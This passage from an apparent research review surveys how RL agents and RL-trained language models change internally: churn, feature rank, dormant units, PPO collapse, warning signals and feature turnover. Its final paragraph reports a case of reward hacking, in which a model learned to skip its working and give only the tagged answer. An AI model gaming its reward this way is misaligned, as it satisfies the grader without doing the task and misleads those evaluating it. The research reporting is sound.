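*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) illustrates the harm in a small world of four connected rooms. There, value churn led PPO to overestimate the value of one corner and explore it too much, and its policy in that room was still weak at the end of training. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated less and learned the optimal route. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) instead uses the difference between successive policies to measure how unstable learning is when choosing the batch size.

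### Churn and learning new tasks

Churn may also contribute to *loss of plasticity*, a decline in an agent's ability to learn new tasks. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) study the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), the matrix of inner products between the network's gradients for every pair of inputs. If the NTK's rank falls, the gradients for different states have become more alike, so an update for one state changes the network's outputs for other states more. They argue that falling rank and rising churn reinforce each other as tasks change.

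To test this, they trained PPO agents on five levels in succession from each of 16 games. A version of CHAIN for changing tasks scored 101.8 in total, compared with 55.0 for plain PPO and 70.8 for an agent that started afresh on each level. In the game they examined most closely, plain PPO's NTK rank fell overall, while the CHAIN agent's stayed high and stable. The penalty makes gradients less alike and also changes the effective size of ordinary updates. When they separated the two effects, most of the benefit came from making gradients less alike.

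This supports a causal role for churn, though perhaps not a universal one. In two supervised image tasks, the method helped but worked less well than simpler methods that keep weights small or near their starting values. In the ten settings with changing tasks reported in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), plain PPO lost NTK rank only on MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. Even there, every method's rank rose and fell as the room size changed, because a random walk in the larger room encountered fewer distinct views. Measured rank therefore depends partly on the inputs, as similarity scores do.

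### Does churn mean that representations drift?

Churn is a change in a network's outputs, which can happen without any change in its hidden features, though the abstract of *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* treats it as the same thing as "representational drift". When Schaul and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained only the readout, churn dropped sharply, which suggests that changes in the features normally account for much of the churn. Any churn that remained came from the readout alone. But freezing the hidden layers also leaves far fewer weights that can change the output, which could explain some of the drop.

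The rate of churn also doesn't show how far the features moved. In state A of the earlier example, a tiny change in the features could have reversed the best action. But if the features rotate and the readout rotates with them, every feature can change without any churn.

Churn also doesn't have to accumulate. Suppose the next update restores state A's original values, the one after reverses them again, and so on. Churn is then 25% at every update, but policies two updates apart are identical, so under the definition of drift this change is noise.

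Measurements over longer gaps suggest that much of R2D2's churn is of this kind. If a random 6% of states switched to another of the 18 actions at each update, about 69% of states would have a different best action after 20 updates, and 94% after 100. Schaul and colleagues found that the actual share rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%, with little increase between 20 and 100 updates. They take this as a sign that churn affects only some states. DoubleDQN's results varied by game. In Skiing, the share after 100 updates was barely larger than after one, but in Gravitar it kept growing.

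But for DoubleDQN, a hundred updates cover only 1,600 frames, which is less than half a minute of play and about 0.001% of training. A slow drift could accompany the rapid switching and be undetectable over so short a period. The frozen-policy experiments covered a much longer period, but they compared only the actions of the frozen policy and the continuing learner. Performance can also deteriorate in that set-up, so a widening difference between the two might reflect forgetting.

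A better test would save checkpoints throughout a plateau, at gaps ranging from one update to a million, measure each one's return separately, and compare their features and actions on the same reference states. If the differences in features and actions levelled off as the gap grew, the agent would be fluctuating around a stable solution. If the features kept diverging but the actions didn't change, that would be behaviour-preserving drift. If the actions also kept diverging, the experimenter could check whether they diverged only in states where several actions were equally good.

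*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable measure for the actions, the difference between two policies' action probabilities averaged over states that the trained policies visit. The paper uses it to compare separately trained agents, which can behave differently even with similar returns, but it would work equally well for checkpoints of one agent. None of these studies of churn reports the other half of the test, a comparison of hidden features between distant checkpoints on a plateau.

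## Internal decline before scores fall

Policy churn occurs within a single update, but other changes build up over millions of updates. A network's features can become less varied, many of its units can stop responding, and it can become slower to learn anything new. Latent decline is when an agent keeps its score during these changes but loses it later. Experiments provide evidence of latent decline in some agents, but the best-known measure of it, feature rank, also falls in agents that go on to perform well.

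### Feature rank, dormant units and capacity loss

*Feature rank* counts the independent directions that carry almost all the variation in a layer's features. Let Φ be a table of features with a row for each state and a column for each of the layer's D units. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_D, measure how strongly the features extend along each direction. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, define rank as the smallest k for which

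(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate rank from the singular values instead of their squares. Suppose a layer of four units has singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.2. The squares of the largest two make up 99.2% of the sum of squares, which passes the 99% threshold, so the rank is 2. Without squaring, even the largest three make up only 98.8% of the total, so the rank is 4. Ranks from different papers are therefore hard to compare, although the various measures tend to rise and fall together.

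For *dormant units*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average activation relative to its layer:

sᵢ = (average of |hᵢ|) / (average of |h| over all units in the layer).

A unit is dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold τ. If four units have average activations of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, dividing by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The last unit is dormant at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0, only units that never respond are dormant, and researchers often call these dead. A dead ReLU unit passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so training rarely revives it.

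*Capacity loss* tests learning directly. The experimenter copies a checkpoint, trains the copy on a new target for a fixed number of steps B, and records the remaining error:

C(θ) = error on the target after B training steps that start from the weights θ.

Moalla and colleagues measure capacity loss by training a network to match the outputs of a separate, randomly initialized network. If a fresh network finished this test with an error of 0.02 and a late checkpoint of the agent finished with an error of 0.30, the agent would have become much worse at learning something new. Rising capacity loss is thus a sign of the loss of plasticity that researchers also see when agents face a series of tasks.

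### From falling rank to dormant units

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues identified the fall in rank in value-based agents. In Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds, rank dropped steeply after an initial period of learning. In agents that learned Atari games *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded play, rank often ended between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Scores generally worsened as rank fell, and eventually both collapsed. Rank also fell faster when agents made more updates for each step of experience.

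They traced the problem to *bootstrapping*, the practice of computing training targets partly from the network's own estimates. When they trained networks on actual returns instead, rank did not collapse. They argue that each round of fitting loses some detail, which is then missing from the next round's targets. Suppose each round preserves 90% of a strong pattern in the estimates and 50% of a weak one. After ten rounds, 35% of the strong pattern would remain but only 0.1% of the weak one, ignoring the reward information added each round.

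Moalla and colleagues credit Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) with the capacity-loss test, which showed that value-based agents get worse at fitting new targets. They also credit Dohare and colleagues with showing, in work from 2021 onward, that PPO agents lose plasticity too.

Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units accumulate during training in DQN and two other kinds of agent. Changing targets seem to be the main cause. In an image classifier with fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell during training. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels, the share rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle. Dormant units also accumulated in agents that learned offline, so the accumulation does not require new experience. Their number fell when the researchers fixed the targets as well.

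Two of their tests come close to demonstrating latent decline. Permanently removing units once they became dormant did not affect an agent's performance, so the units' dormancy would not show up in a reward curve. But when a trained network with many dormant units was then trained to imitate a better agent, its performance got worse as this training went on, while a randomly initialized network kept improving.

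Repairing dormant units gives better evidence of their effect than comparing an old network with a new one, because those networks also differ in other ways. The researchers' method, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Resetting a unit that never responds leaves the network's output unchanged and affects only what the agent can learn next. Most of the experiments used τ = 0.1, which also resets weakly responding units and so alters the output slightly. ReDo raised DQN's scores across 17 Atari games and prevented the drop in performance that otherwise occurred when DQN made up to eight times its usual number of updates per step of experience.

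### Decline and collapse in PPO

Moalla and colleagues looked for the same problems in PPO, whose limit on changes in action probabilities should prevent sudden damage. They trained agents on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four simulated robots (an ant, a cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper) for 5 million, testing both ReLU and tanh units on each robot. They ran every configuration with five random seeds and used separate networks for the actor and critic.

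PPO collects a batch of experience and then trains on it several times, and each pass is called an *epoch*. Moalla and colleagues used 4, 6 or 8 epochs in Atari and 10, 15 or 20 for the robots. They varied the number because they expected more updates per batch to speed up any deterioration, and they found this effect.

The actor's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot combinations. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and for three of the four robots. In every game and task, the *pre-activations* of the last hidden layer (the inputs to its ReLU or tanh) grew steadily larger. Capacity loss rose for both the actor and the critic, with a sharp increase for the actor around the time its rank collapsed.

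After a collapse, nearly all the units in the actor's last hidden layer were dead. The actor's output then depended only on the constant bias terms, so it gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. In Phoenix, Moalla and colleagues' main example, the critic's rank was still high at that point, so a failing critic does not explain the collapse. The agents did not recover. Successive rounds of training improved PPO's objective less and less, and the high capacity loss suggests that the network could no longer learn a better policy.

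Moalla and colleagues plot rank and return over time but do not count how often rank fell while return was still flat or rising. Their totals imply that rank declined in at least two Atari games in which performance did not collapse. In the games where performance did collapse, they describe a gradual deterioration followed by a final stage in which the actor's rank and performance fell together. The gradual deterioration fits the definition of latent decline, but it would be hard to use as a warning. Growth in pre-activations, for example, was just as present in games where performance never collapsed.

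Some apparent false alarms may have been early signs of collapses that had not happened yet. In Phoenix, agents trained with the standard four epochs eventually collapsed when training lasted twice as long.

Moalla and colleagues also calculated rank on the states the current policy was visiting rather than on a fixed set, so a narrower range of states could explain part of the fall in rank. Their capacity test avoids this problem because it gives every checkpoint the same inputs.

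### How dead units defeat PPO's clipping

PPO enforces its limit by *clipping*. In the Atari experiments, once an action that turned out well has become 10% more likely in some state than it was when the agent collected the batch, that state's updates stop raising the action's probability. But updates from other states can still raise it. Churn can carry a PPO policy past its limit for the same reason. While different states have clearly different features, an update for one has little effect on another. As units die, the features of different states become more alike, and so do their updates.

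Moalla and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a layer with one live unit. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The agent chooses between two actions that start out equally likely, and the first action turned out well in both states. Let d be the difference between the two actions' readout weights. The probability of the first action is then

1 / (1 + e^(−d)) in state x, and 1 / (1 + e^(−3d)) in state y.

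Clipping should cap both probabilities at 55%. State y reaches that limit when d is about 0.067, and its own updates stop. In state x the probability is still only 51.7%, so updates from x keep raising d until it reaches about 0.2. By then the probability in y is about 65%, an increase of 15 percentage points instead of the permitted 5. If the activations have opposite signs, each state's updates push the other's probability down, and one can end up below its starting value.

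Measurements from the full agents fit this account. Action probabilities exceeded the limit most when nearly all units were dead and rank was extremely low, in single digits for Atari. Among agents with richer features, Moalla and colleagues found no significant relationship between rank and how far the probabilities exceeded the limit, and they accept that the link holds mainly around the collapse. The mechanism can explain why a damaged agent fails so suddenly and completely, but not why its features deteriorate.

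### Restraining the features

To test whether the features matter causally, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty called Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) to the training loss:

average of ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖² over the states in the batch.

Here φ(s) is the vector of pre-activations in the actor's last hidden layer, and φ_old(s) is its value when the agent collected the batch. The penalty uses pre-activations because a dead ReLU unit passes no gradient, so a penalty on its activation could not affect the unit.

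The experiments with PFO used the games and tasks with the worst collapses, with 15 runs per method in each. In the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO raised rank, reduced dead units, lowered capacity loss and kept action probabilities closer to the limit, and performance no longer collapsed. This is good evidence that restraining changes in the features can prevent a later fall in return. It doesn't show that all drift is harmful, since PFO limits how far features move in each round of training, not how far they move in total.

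The PFO result also doesn't show that rank was what mattered, because PFO improved every measure at once. Under other interventions, rank and performance did not always change together. Resetting the running averages kept by the Adam optimizer, or making them adapt faster, raised rank in the Atari games but did not reliably prevent collapse. Letting the actor and critic share their hidden layers lowered rank in Phoenix and NameThisGame, yet the worst runs performed better. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing layers led both rank and performance to collapse. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards.

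All these agents used fairly small networks without normalization layers, weight decay or memory, so the rates of collapse may not carry over to other designs.

### When rank falls and performance does not

In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between rank and performance in a much wider range of agents. Among agents trained with one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, those with higher rank scored better. When the researchers included more kinds of model and more varied settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

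In 256 configurations of an offline DQN agent on two Atari games, rank and performance were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units but not in those with tanh units. Dead ReLU units are a likely reason for the difference. If 500 of a layer's 512 units are dead, its rank can be at most 12. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the number of dead units closely tracked rank at the end of training.

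They also found cases in which rank gave the wrong answer:

- DQN had a much lower rank than an agent trained to copy the recorded actions, but it scored higher. It also coped better when the researchers shifted or rescaled the game's images.
- Adding a second training objective with a large weight prevented rank from collapsing but made the agent play worse.
- When they froze an agent's policy and trained a copy of the agent on the experience it generated, the copy's rank stayed level while its performance collapsed.

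That last result is the most troubling for anyone who wants to use rank as a warning sign, because monitoring rank would not have detected the collapse.

Çağatan and Akgün (2024), in *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that learn Atari games while also training to predict their own future features. They compared several versions of the prediction objective and found that rank usually settled at similar levels. Where it differed, the differences did not correlate with performance. The same was true of dormant units. However, their agents trained on the equivalent of only about two hours of play, which may be too short for slow deterioration to matter.

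Low rank can be harmless because an agent does not need to represent everything about a state. The network could discard every direction in feature space that its readout doesn't use without changing any scores. In the five-by-five room, a critic needs only one feature, equal to the value of the square. Squares at the same distance from the goal would then have identical representations, and the critic would still predict return correctly.

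Relying on a single feature becomes a problem if the goal moves. The top-left and bottom-right corners are both four moves from a goal in the top-right corner, so the feature has the same value for both. If the goal moves to the top-left, one corner is the goal and the other is eight moves away. No readout could tell them apart from that one feature, so the hidden layers would have to learn a new one. They can do this if their units still respond, but may not be able to if most of the units are dead. The same low rank can therefore reflect either efficient compression or lasting damage.

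Training in Gulcehre and colleagues' DQN agents fits this distinction. Rank first collapsed within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, but this collapse was harmless and few units were dead. Rank then rose and levelled off as the agents learned more complex behaviour. In some long runs it collapsed again, often to 1. This time many units were dead, and performance often collapsed too. A researcher who looked only at rank could not have told the two collapses apart.

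The most useful internal measure may change during training. Gulcehre and colleagues tried to pick the best learning rate for an offline agent without testing the agent in the game. After 2 million updates, choosing the agent with the highest rank worked better than choosing the one with the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, the reverse was true.

Rank could still be a useful warning sign despite these results, because most of them compare different agents, whereas a warning depends on change within one agent. An agent with tanh units may have a higher rank than one with ReLU units without performing any better, but a sudden fall in the ReLU agent's own rank could still be a sign of trouble.

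The 2025 and 2026 studies of churn and plasticity measured the rank of the network's gradients, not of its features, so they do not settle whether low feature rank is a reason for concern. On current evidence, many dead units and a rising capacity loss are better reasons for concern than low feature rank alone.

### Warning signs in language-model agents

Researchers who train language models as agents have looked for simpler warning signs in statistics that training already produces, such as the spread of rewards and the *entropy*, or randomness, of the model's outputs. These statistics describe the agent's results and word choices, not its internal features, so researchers can use them to detect a coming collapse without learning whether any representation has changed.

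In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with PPO and GRPO on four tasks: a gambling choice, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and simulated online shopping. On the simpler tasks, agents often improved and then collapsed. In the gambling task, for example, their reasoning was varied at first but later repeated stock phrases. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the *Echo Trap*.

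In Frozen Lake with PPO, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, but average reward did not collapse until step 90, and the agent performed almost perfectly in between. This is the clearest early warning in the results. The other PPO runs were less encouraging. In the gambling task, the standard deviation reached its lowest point around step 70, and average reward then kept rising until about step 120. In Sokoban, both measures fell together near step 10, so there was no early warning.

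A narrower spread of rewards is ambiguous because success also causes it. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rewards of an agent that succeeds with probability p have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.22 when it succeeds 95% of the time. An alarm based on a falling standard deviation would go off for every agent that mastered the task. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their signals appear in runs that stay healthy.

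Training only on the starting situations with the most varied rewards helped prevent collapse. With the most varied 75%, the PPO agent in Frozen Lake stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100. With the most varied 50%, it did not collapse.

A later study, Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), did test its alarm on healthy runs. Wang used GRPO to train language models of three sizes, mainly on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned a reward for completing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. With GRPO's usual normalization, every agent that kept receiving this bonus failed. In the household tasks, the agents eventually predicted their observations perfectly but completed no tasks.

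This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn prediction bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as large as if some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Bonuses ten times smaller would give the same advantages. When Wang removed the division, the medium-sized model succeeded 51.6% of the time, about the same as its 49.5% without the bonus.

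In the failed run with that model, success rose to 34% at step 25, began to fall around step 45, and reached zero at step 85. Wang used four collapsed runs to build a rule that gives a warning when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and the average episode lasts at least 95% of the maximum length. On three other collapses, the rule gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also flagged one of eleven runs that looked healthy during training, but this may not have been a false alarm, because a later evaluation found that the agent was performing below the baseline.

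These results are promising but rest on very few runs. Three detections out of three are statistically compatible with a true detection rate of only about 30%, and one false alarm in eleven is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 40%.

The lead times also run to the collapse rather than to the start of the decline. In the household tasks, episodes end after at most 50 steps, so the rule can trigger only when the average length is at least 47.5 steps. If successful episodes took 25 steps on average, at most 10% of episodes could be succeeding at that point. Success would probably already be low when the alarm went off, so the rule does not detect problems while scores are still high.

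Timing matters because none of the remedies Wang tried rescued an agent after it had collapsed. Phasing out the bonus early, while success was still rising, saved the agent, which finished at 40%, but phasing it out more slowly did not.

The rule would also miss some failures. In a separate experiment with the largest model, Wang removed the bonus and instead trained the model directly to predict its observations. Two of three runs collapsed, one after reaching a success rate of 72%. In at least one of these collapses, episodes did not reach their maximum length, so the rule's third condition would not have been met.

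Entropy is especially unreliable on its own. One of Wang's successful agents had very low entropy for a long period before its success rate rose from 28% to 59% within a few steps. An alarm based only on low entropy would have stopped that run just before it improved. Entropy also doesn't move in a consistent direction when agents fail. It fell before the collapses that Wang's rule detected, then rose afterwards. In the RAGEN experiments, entropy declined steadily during successful learning and often rose suddenly or changed erratically when training collapsed. Moalla and colleagues' collapsed PPO agents ended with high entropy because they chose actions almost at random in every state.

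Averages can also conceal a change confined to particular situations. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes language-model agents that call external tools, such as a search engine. For each word fragment, or token, that the model produced, the researchers compared its current probability with its probability under a reference model:

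r = log(current probability / reference probability).

Over training, the 95th percentile of |r| grew steadily for text produced after tool calls, while for text produced before them it stayed fairly stable or fell. Average reward, loss and entropy showed no matching change.

Measuring the two kinds of text separately can reveal a change that barely shows in the overall figures. Suppose |r| starts at 0.1 for every token, and a quarter of all tokens follow a tool call. Then |r| rises to 2 for 8% of the tokens in that quarter, so their probabilities have changed by a factor of more than seven. The overall average rises only to 0.138, and the overall 95th percentile stays at 0.1 because only 2% of all tokens have changed. Among tokens that follow a tool call, the 95th percentile rises from 0.1 to 2.

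Microsoft describes these experiments as small, gives no false-alarm rate, and does not report that reward later fell in the same runs. It says the pattern matches what its engineers have seen in longer training runs, where problems appeared late. Since r measures the model's token choices, its growth is better evidence of an unseen policy change than of latent decline. The growth largely disappeared when the researchers restricted what the tools could return, so unusual tool outputs probably caused it.

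## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Microsoft's measurements cover only what a language model writes, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined its internals. They find that reinforcement learning moves a language model's weights very little and, by broad measures, barely changes its representations. Finer measures detect changes, mostly early in training and close to the output. None of these studies tests whether the changes continue once reward has truly plateaued.

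Unlike an Atari agent, a language model has rich representations before reinforcement learning begins, because developers have already trained it to predict huge amounts of text. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and each token it writes is an action. Most of the studies here use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer, for example to a maths problem, and rewards the model if the answer is correct.

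### How far the weights move

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, followed models through a stage called mid-training, which used about 27 billion tokens of maths, code, science and general text, and then through reinforcement learning. They measured how far the weights moved as a fraction of their original size. For the 8-billion-parameter model Granite-3.3, this fraction was 0.175 in mid-training and 0.0003 in reinforcement learning, about 580 times less. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights by at least 1%, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5% by that much.

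Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that training changed between 5% and 30% of the parameters across seven algorithms and ten models, and left the rest effectively unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all of the weight matrices, and the change to each matrix was almost full-rank, meaning it could affect activity in nearly every direction. Sparse updates therefore don't confine the change to a small part of the representation.

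A likely reason for such small updates is that the model learns from its own answers. Each update makes some of those answers more likely and others less likely, whereas supervised training pushes the model toward text that someone else wrote. According to Runwal and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues also identify training on text the model already tends to produce as a key cause of the sparsity.

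The size of the weight change is a poor predictor of its effect. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Granite-3.3 without mid-training, the weights moved about as far as they did with mid-training, but the model's final maths scores were about 37 points lower.

Studies differ on when the weights move. In *PRISM*, most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps. The distance from the starting weights then levelled off, even though many benchmark scores were still rising. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report instead that weights change almost linearly over training. They fitted a line to each weight's path, and for over 70% of weights in their main model, the line explained more than 70% of the variation (R² above 0.7). The same held in 13 settings, with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

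These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a weight can change at an uneven rate and still have a high R² in a linear fit. A weight that covered 80% of its distance by step 400 of 960 and then gradually levelled off would still have an R² of about 0.83. The evidence that the direction persists is stronger. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 ordinary training steps with 100 steps that extended the recent movement of the weights. With 180 ordinary steps, the model matched a competition-maths score that normally took 1,100. Movement this predictable resembles slow learning in a consistent direction more than a random walk.

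### Representations before and after

Runwal and colleagues gave the same texts to three 8-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. Two of the models, Granite-3.3 and LLaMA-3.1, are standard transformers, and the third, Nemotron-H, combines a transformer with another design. The researchers used 200 texts each from Wikipedia, a collection of web pages, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a text, then used linear CKA to compare the representations from before and after training.

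The paper summarizes the result as a CKA above 0.998 throughout, and the lowest score it lists for any layer, model or source is 0.9993. Using only 200 inputs can inflate CKA, but this probably doesn't explain the high scores, because the same procedure gave a score as low as about 0.41 for the effect of mid-training.

A model's abilities can change a lot even when CKA is 0.999. On 200 maths problems kept out of training, reinforcement learning raised LLaMA-3.1's success rate from 43.1% to 64.6% and Nemotron-H's from 61.6% to 83.0%.

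Averaging over tokens makes CKA even less sensitive than usual. If training changed the activity at one token in a hundred by as much as the averages typically differ between texts, the average for each text would move by only 1% of that difference. CKA falls with the square of a small disturbance, so the score would still be about 0.9999. The inputs were also texts for the models to read rather than solutions they had written, so the measurement could entirely miss a change that appears only while a model is solving a problem.

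Nabi, whose probes for maths and factual questions pointed in different directions before and after GRPO, also found a far larger change in activations. On the same prompts, the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations was only 0.49 by the final layer. This does not strictly contradict *PRISM*, because CKA, unlike cosine similarity, ignores rotation. But a similarity this low would be surprising if GRPO had changed the weights as little as it did in *PRISM*. Nabi used a public checkpoint that someone else had trained, so something other than GRPO may have caused part of the difference.

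### Which features change

Du and colleagues used their shared autoencoder to look for changes in individual features. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems. They compared 13 checkpoints, including the original model, at layer 27 of 28. They recorded activity at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its answer, and the autoencoder described each recording using 32 of its 12,288 features.

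To measure turnover, they divided the number of features active in both the original model and a later checkpoint by the number active in either. This overlap fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716, which they describe as about 28% turnover. The 28% includes both the features that dropped out and the ones that replaced them. If the two sets are the same size, about 17% of the original features dropped out.

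Features changed most near the output. The largest shift in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Most of the change happened early in training, with about 86% of the total growth in feature activity complete by step 50. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. Those that shrank responded more to connecting text and to the people, objects and units in the problem.

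This pattern makes sense because the reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore measured both strict accuracy, which required the wrapper as the reward did, and lenient accuracy, which ignored it. They then ran their steering test, adding the strengthened features to the original model without further training.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in a wrapper |
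|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of training to within the margin of error, but adding random directions didn't. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, about 80% of the gain. The change in lenient accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the early improvement in reward therefore came from formatting. The original model often found the right answer but didn't present it in a form the grader accepted.

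Other features mattered for the arithmetic itself. Removing one such set from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. The trained model kept these features active as it wrote, but they faded in the original model. A recording at the last token of the prompt can't capture this difference.

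The autoencoder also left 52% to 54% of the variation in activity unexplained. The turnover figure doesn't cover that part of the representation, which could have been either more or less stable than the part the autoencoder explained.

### How high CKA and feature turnover fit together

A CKA near 1 is compatible with a 28% turnover of features because CKA mostly reflects high-variance directions, while turnover counts every active feature equally, however weak. The autoencoder also keeps only the 32 strongest features, so a tiny change can push one feature below the cut-off and another above it.

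Suppose a layer's activity consists of 32 independent features, 27 with a variance of 1 and five with a variance of 0.01. Training leaves the 27 strong features alone and replaces the five weak ones with five new ones of the same strength. The overlap is then 27 shared features out of 37 in total, or 0.73, close to the figure that Du and colleagues found. CKA is

27 / (27 + 5 × 0.01²) = 27 / 27.0005 ≈ 0.99998.

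Whether the turnover matters depends on what the weak features do. They might be noise near the cut-off, or one of them might determine how the model formats its answer. The steering experiment suggests that at least some of the features that changed most affected the model's behaviour.

The two studies also differ in their models and in where they measured activity. Runwal and colleagues tested larger models that had already been trained on long chains of reasoning in mid-training, and averaged activity over whole texts. Du and colleagues tested a small model that still had to learn the answer format, and measured activity only at the token where it was about to start writing. Neither group applied the other's measure to its own checkpoints, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the models.

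### The search for a true plateau

The plateau test outlined for Atari agents, which compares distant checkpoints on the same inputs, would also suit language models. The learning rate would have to stay high during the plateau, and the model would have to get some answers wrong so that GRPO still had a learning signal. No study covered here meets all these conditions, though several come close on one of them.

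Du and colleagues attribute the plateau in reward to a learning-rate schedule that gradually shrank the updates. They report that when they restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. The model could therefore still improve. The plateau was also a poor place to look for drift, because smaller updates slow changes in the features as well as gains in reward.

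The size of that later gain is uncertain. It may be measured from the original model instead of the plateau, because the paper's table labels the starting point "base" and only 10.8% of the answers there had a wrapper. That is close to the original model's 9.2% and far from the 53.3% after the first round of training. The test also appears to have had 120 problems, which fits both the percentages and the margins of error in the steering experiment. If so, the rise is from 36 correct answers to 49, slightly less than two standard errors. Du and colleagues don't report how the features changed during the extra training.

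The closest example of a plateau is in Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026). They examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, between steps 200 and 2,600 of reinforcement learning. Over these steps, its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. They inserted arithmetic errors into solutions and, at each checkpoint, trained a new linear probe to detect the errors from the model's activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with an error above a random one without. For one kind of error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a spread within sampling error, and it was similarly stable for the other two kinds.

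A different probe did find a change. It distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the token where the model gives its final answer, but did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. The model's activity therefore changed detectably while its accuracy barely rose. The change was near the end of the answer, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that training mainly affected how answers were presented.

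Bangera and Gupta conclude that training left the model's representation of errors unchanged, but retrained probes show only that the information was still there. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) tracked vision-language models over 11 checkpoints. Probe accuracy stayed roughly flat in the part of the network that processes images, but the paper likewise notes that this doesn't rule out drift. In the language layers, probe accuracy rose, mostly early in training.

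The AUROC of 0.93 doesn't show that the change was large, either. Two groups of normally distributed values reach that score if their averages differ by about two standard deviations along a single direction. If each checkpoint wrote its own solutions, as the procedure seems to imply, the probe could have detected differences in the text leading up to the answer.

Whether a model has reached a plateau can also depend on the test. In the standard training run that Wang and colleagues describe, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 86.6% at both step 800 and step 1,200. Over the same 400 steps, accuracy on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, rose from 34.9% to 38.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of texts changed nearly linearly, and they report a similar pattern in its activations. These results suggest that a model's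 internal activity can keep changing while one score stays flat. Some of that change was probably learning, since the AIME score was still improving.

Models with equal accuracy can also differ in what they can learn next. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or in a direction chosen at random. All three versions solved about 80% of the puzzles. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the version trained on both methods solved at least 95%, while the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The three versions were trained separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a single model drifts between such states while its reward stays stable.

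### Drift in the written reasoning

A model's text can change drastically while its reward stays high. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the average response to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to skip the working and give only the tagged answer, which they call reward hacking. On problems outside the training set, the model still wrote solutions of normal length.

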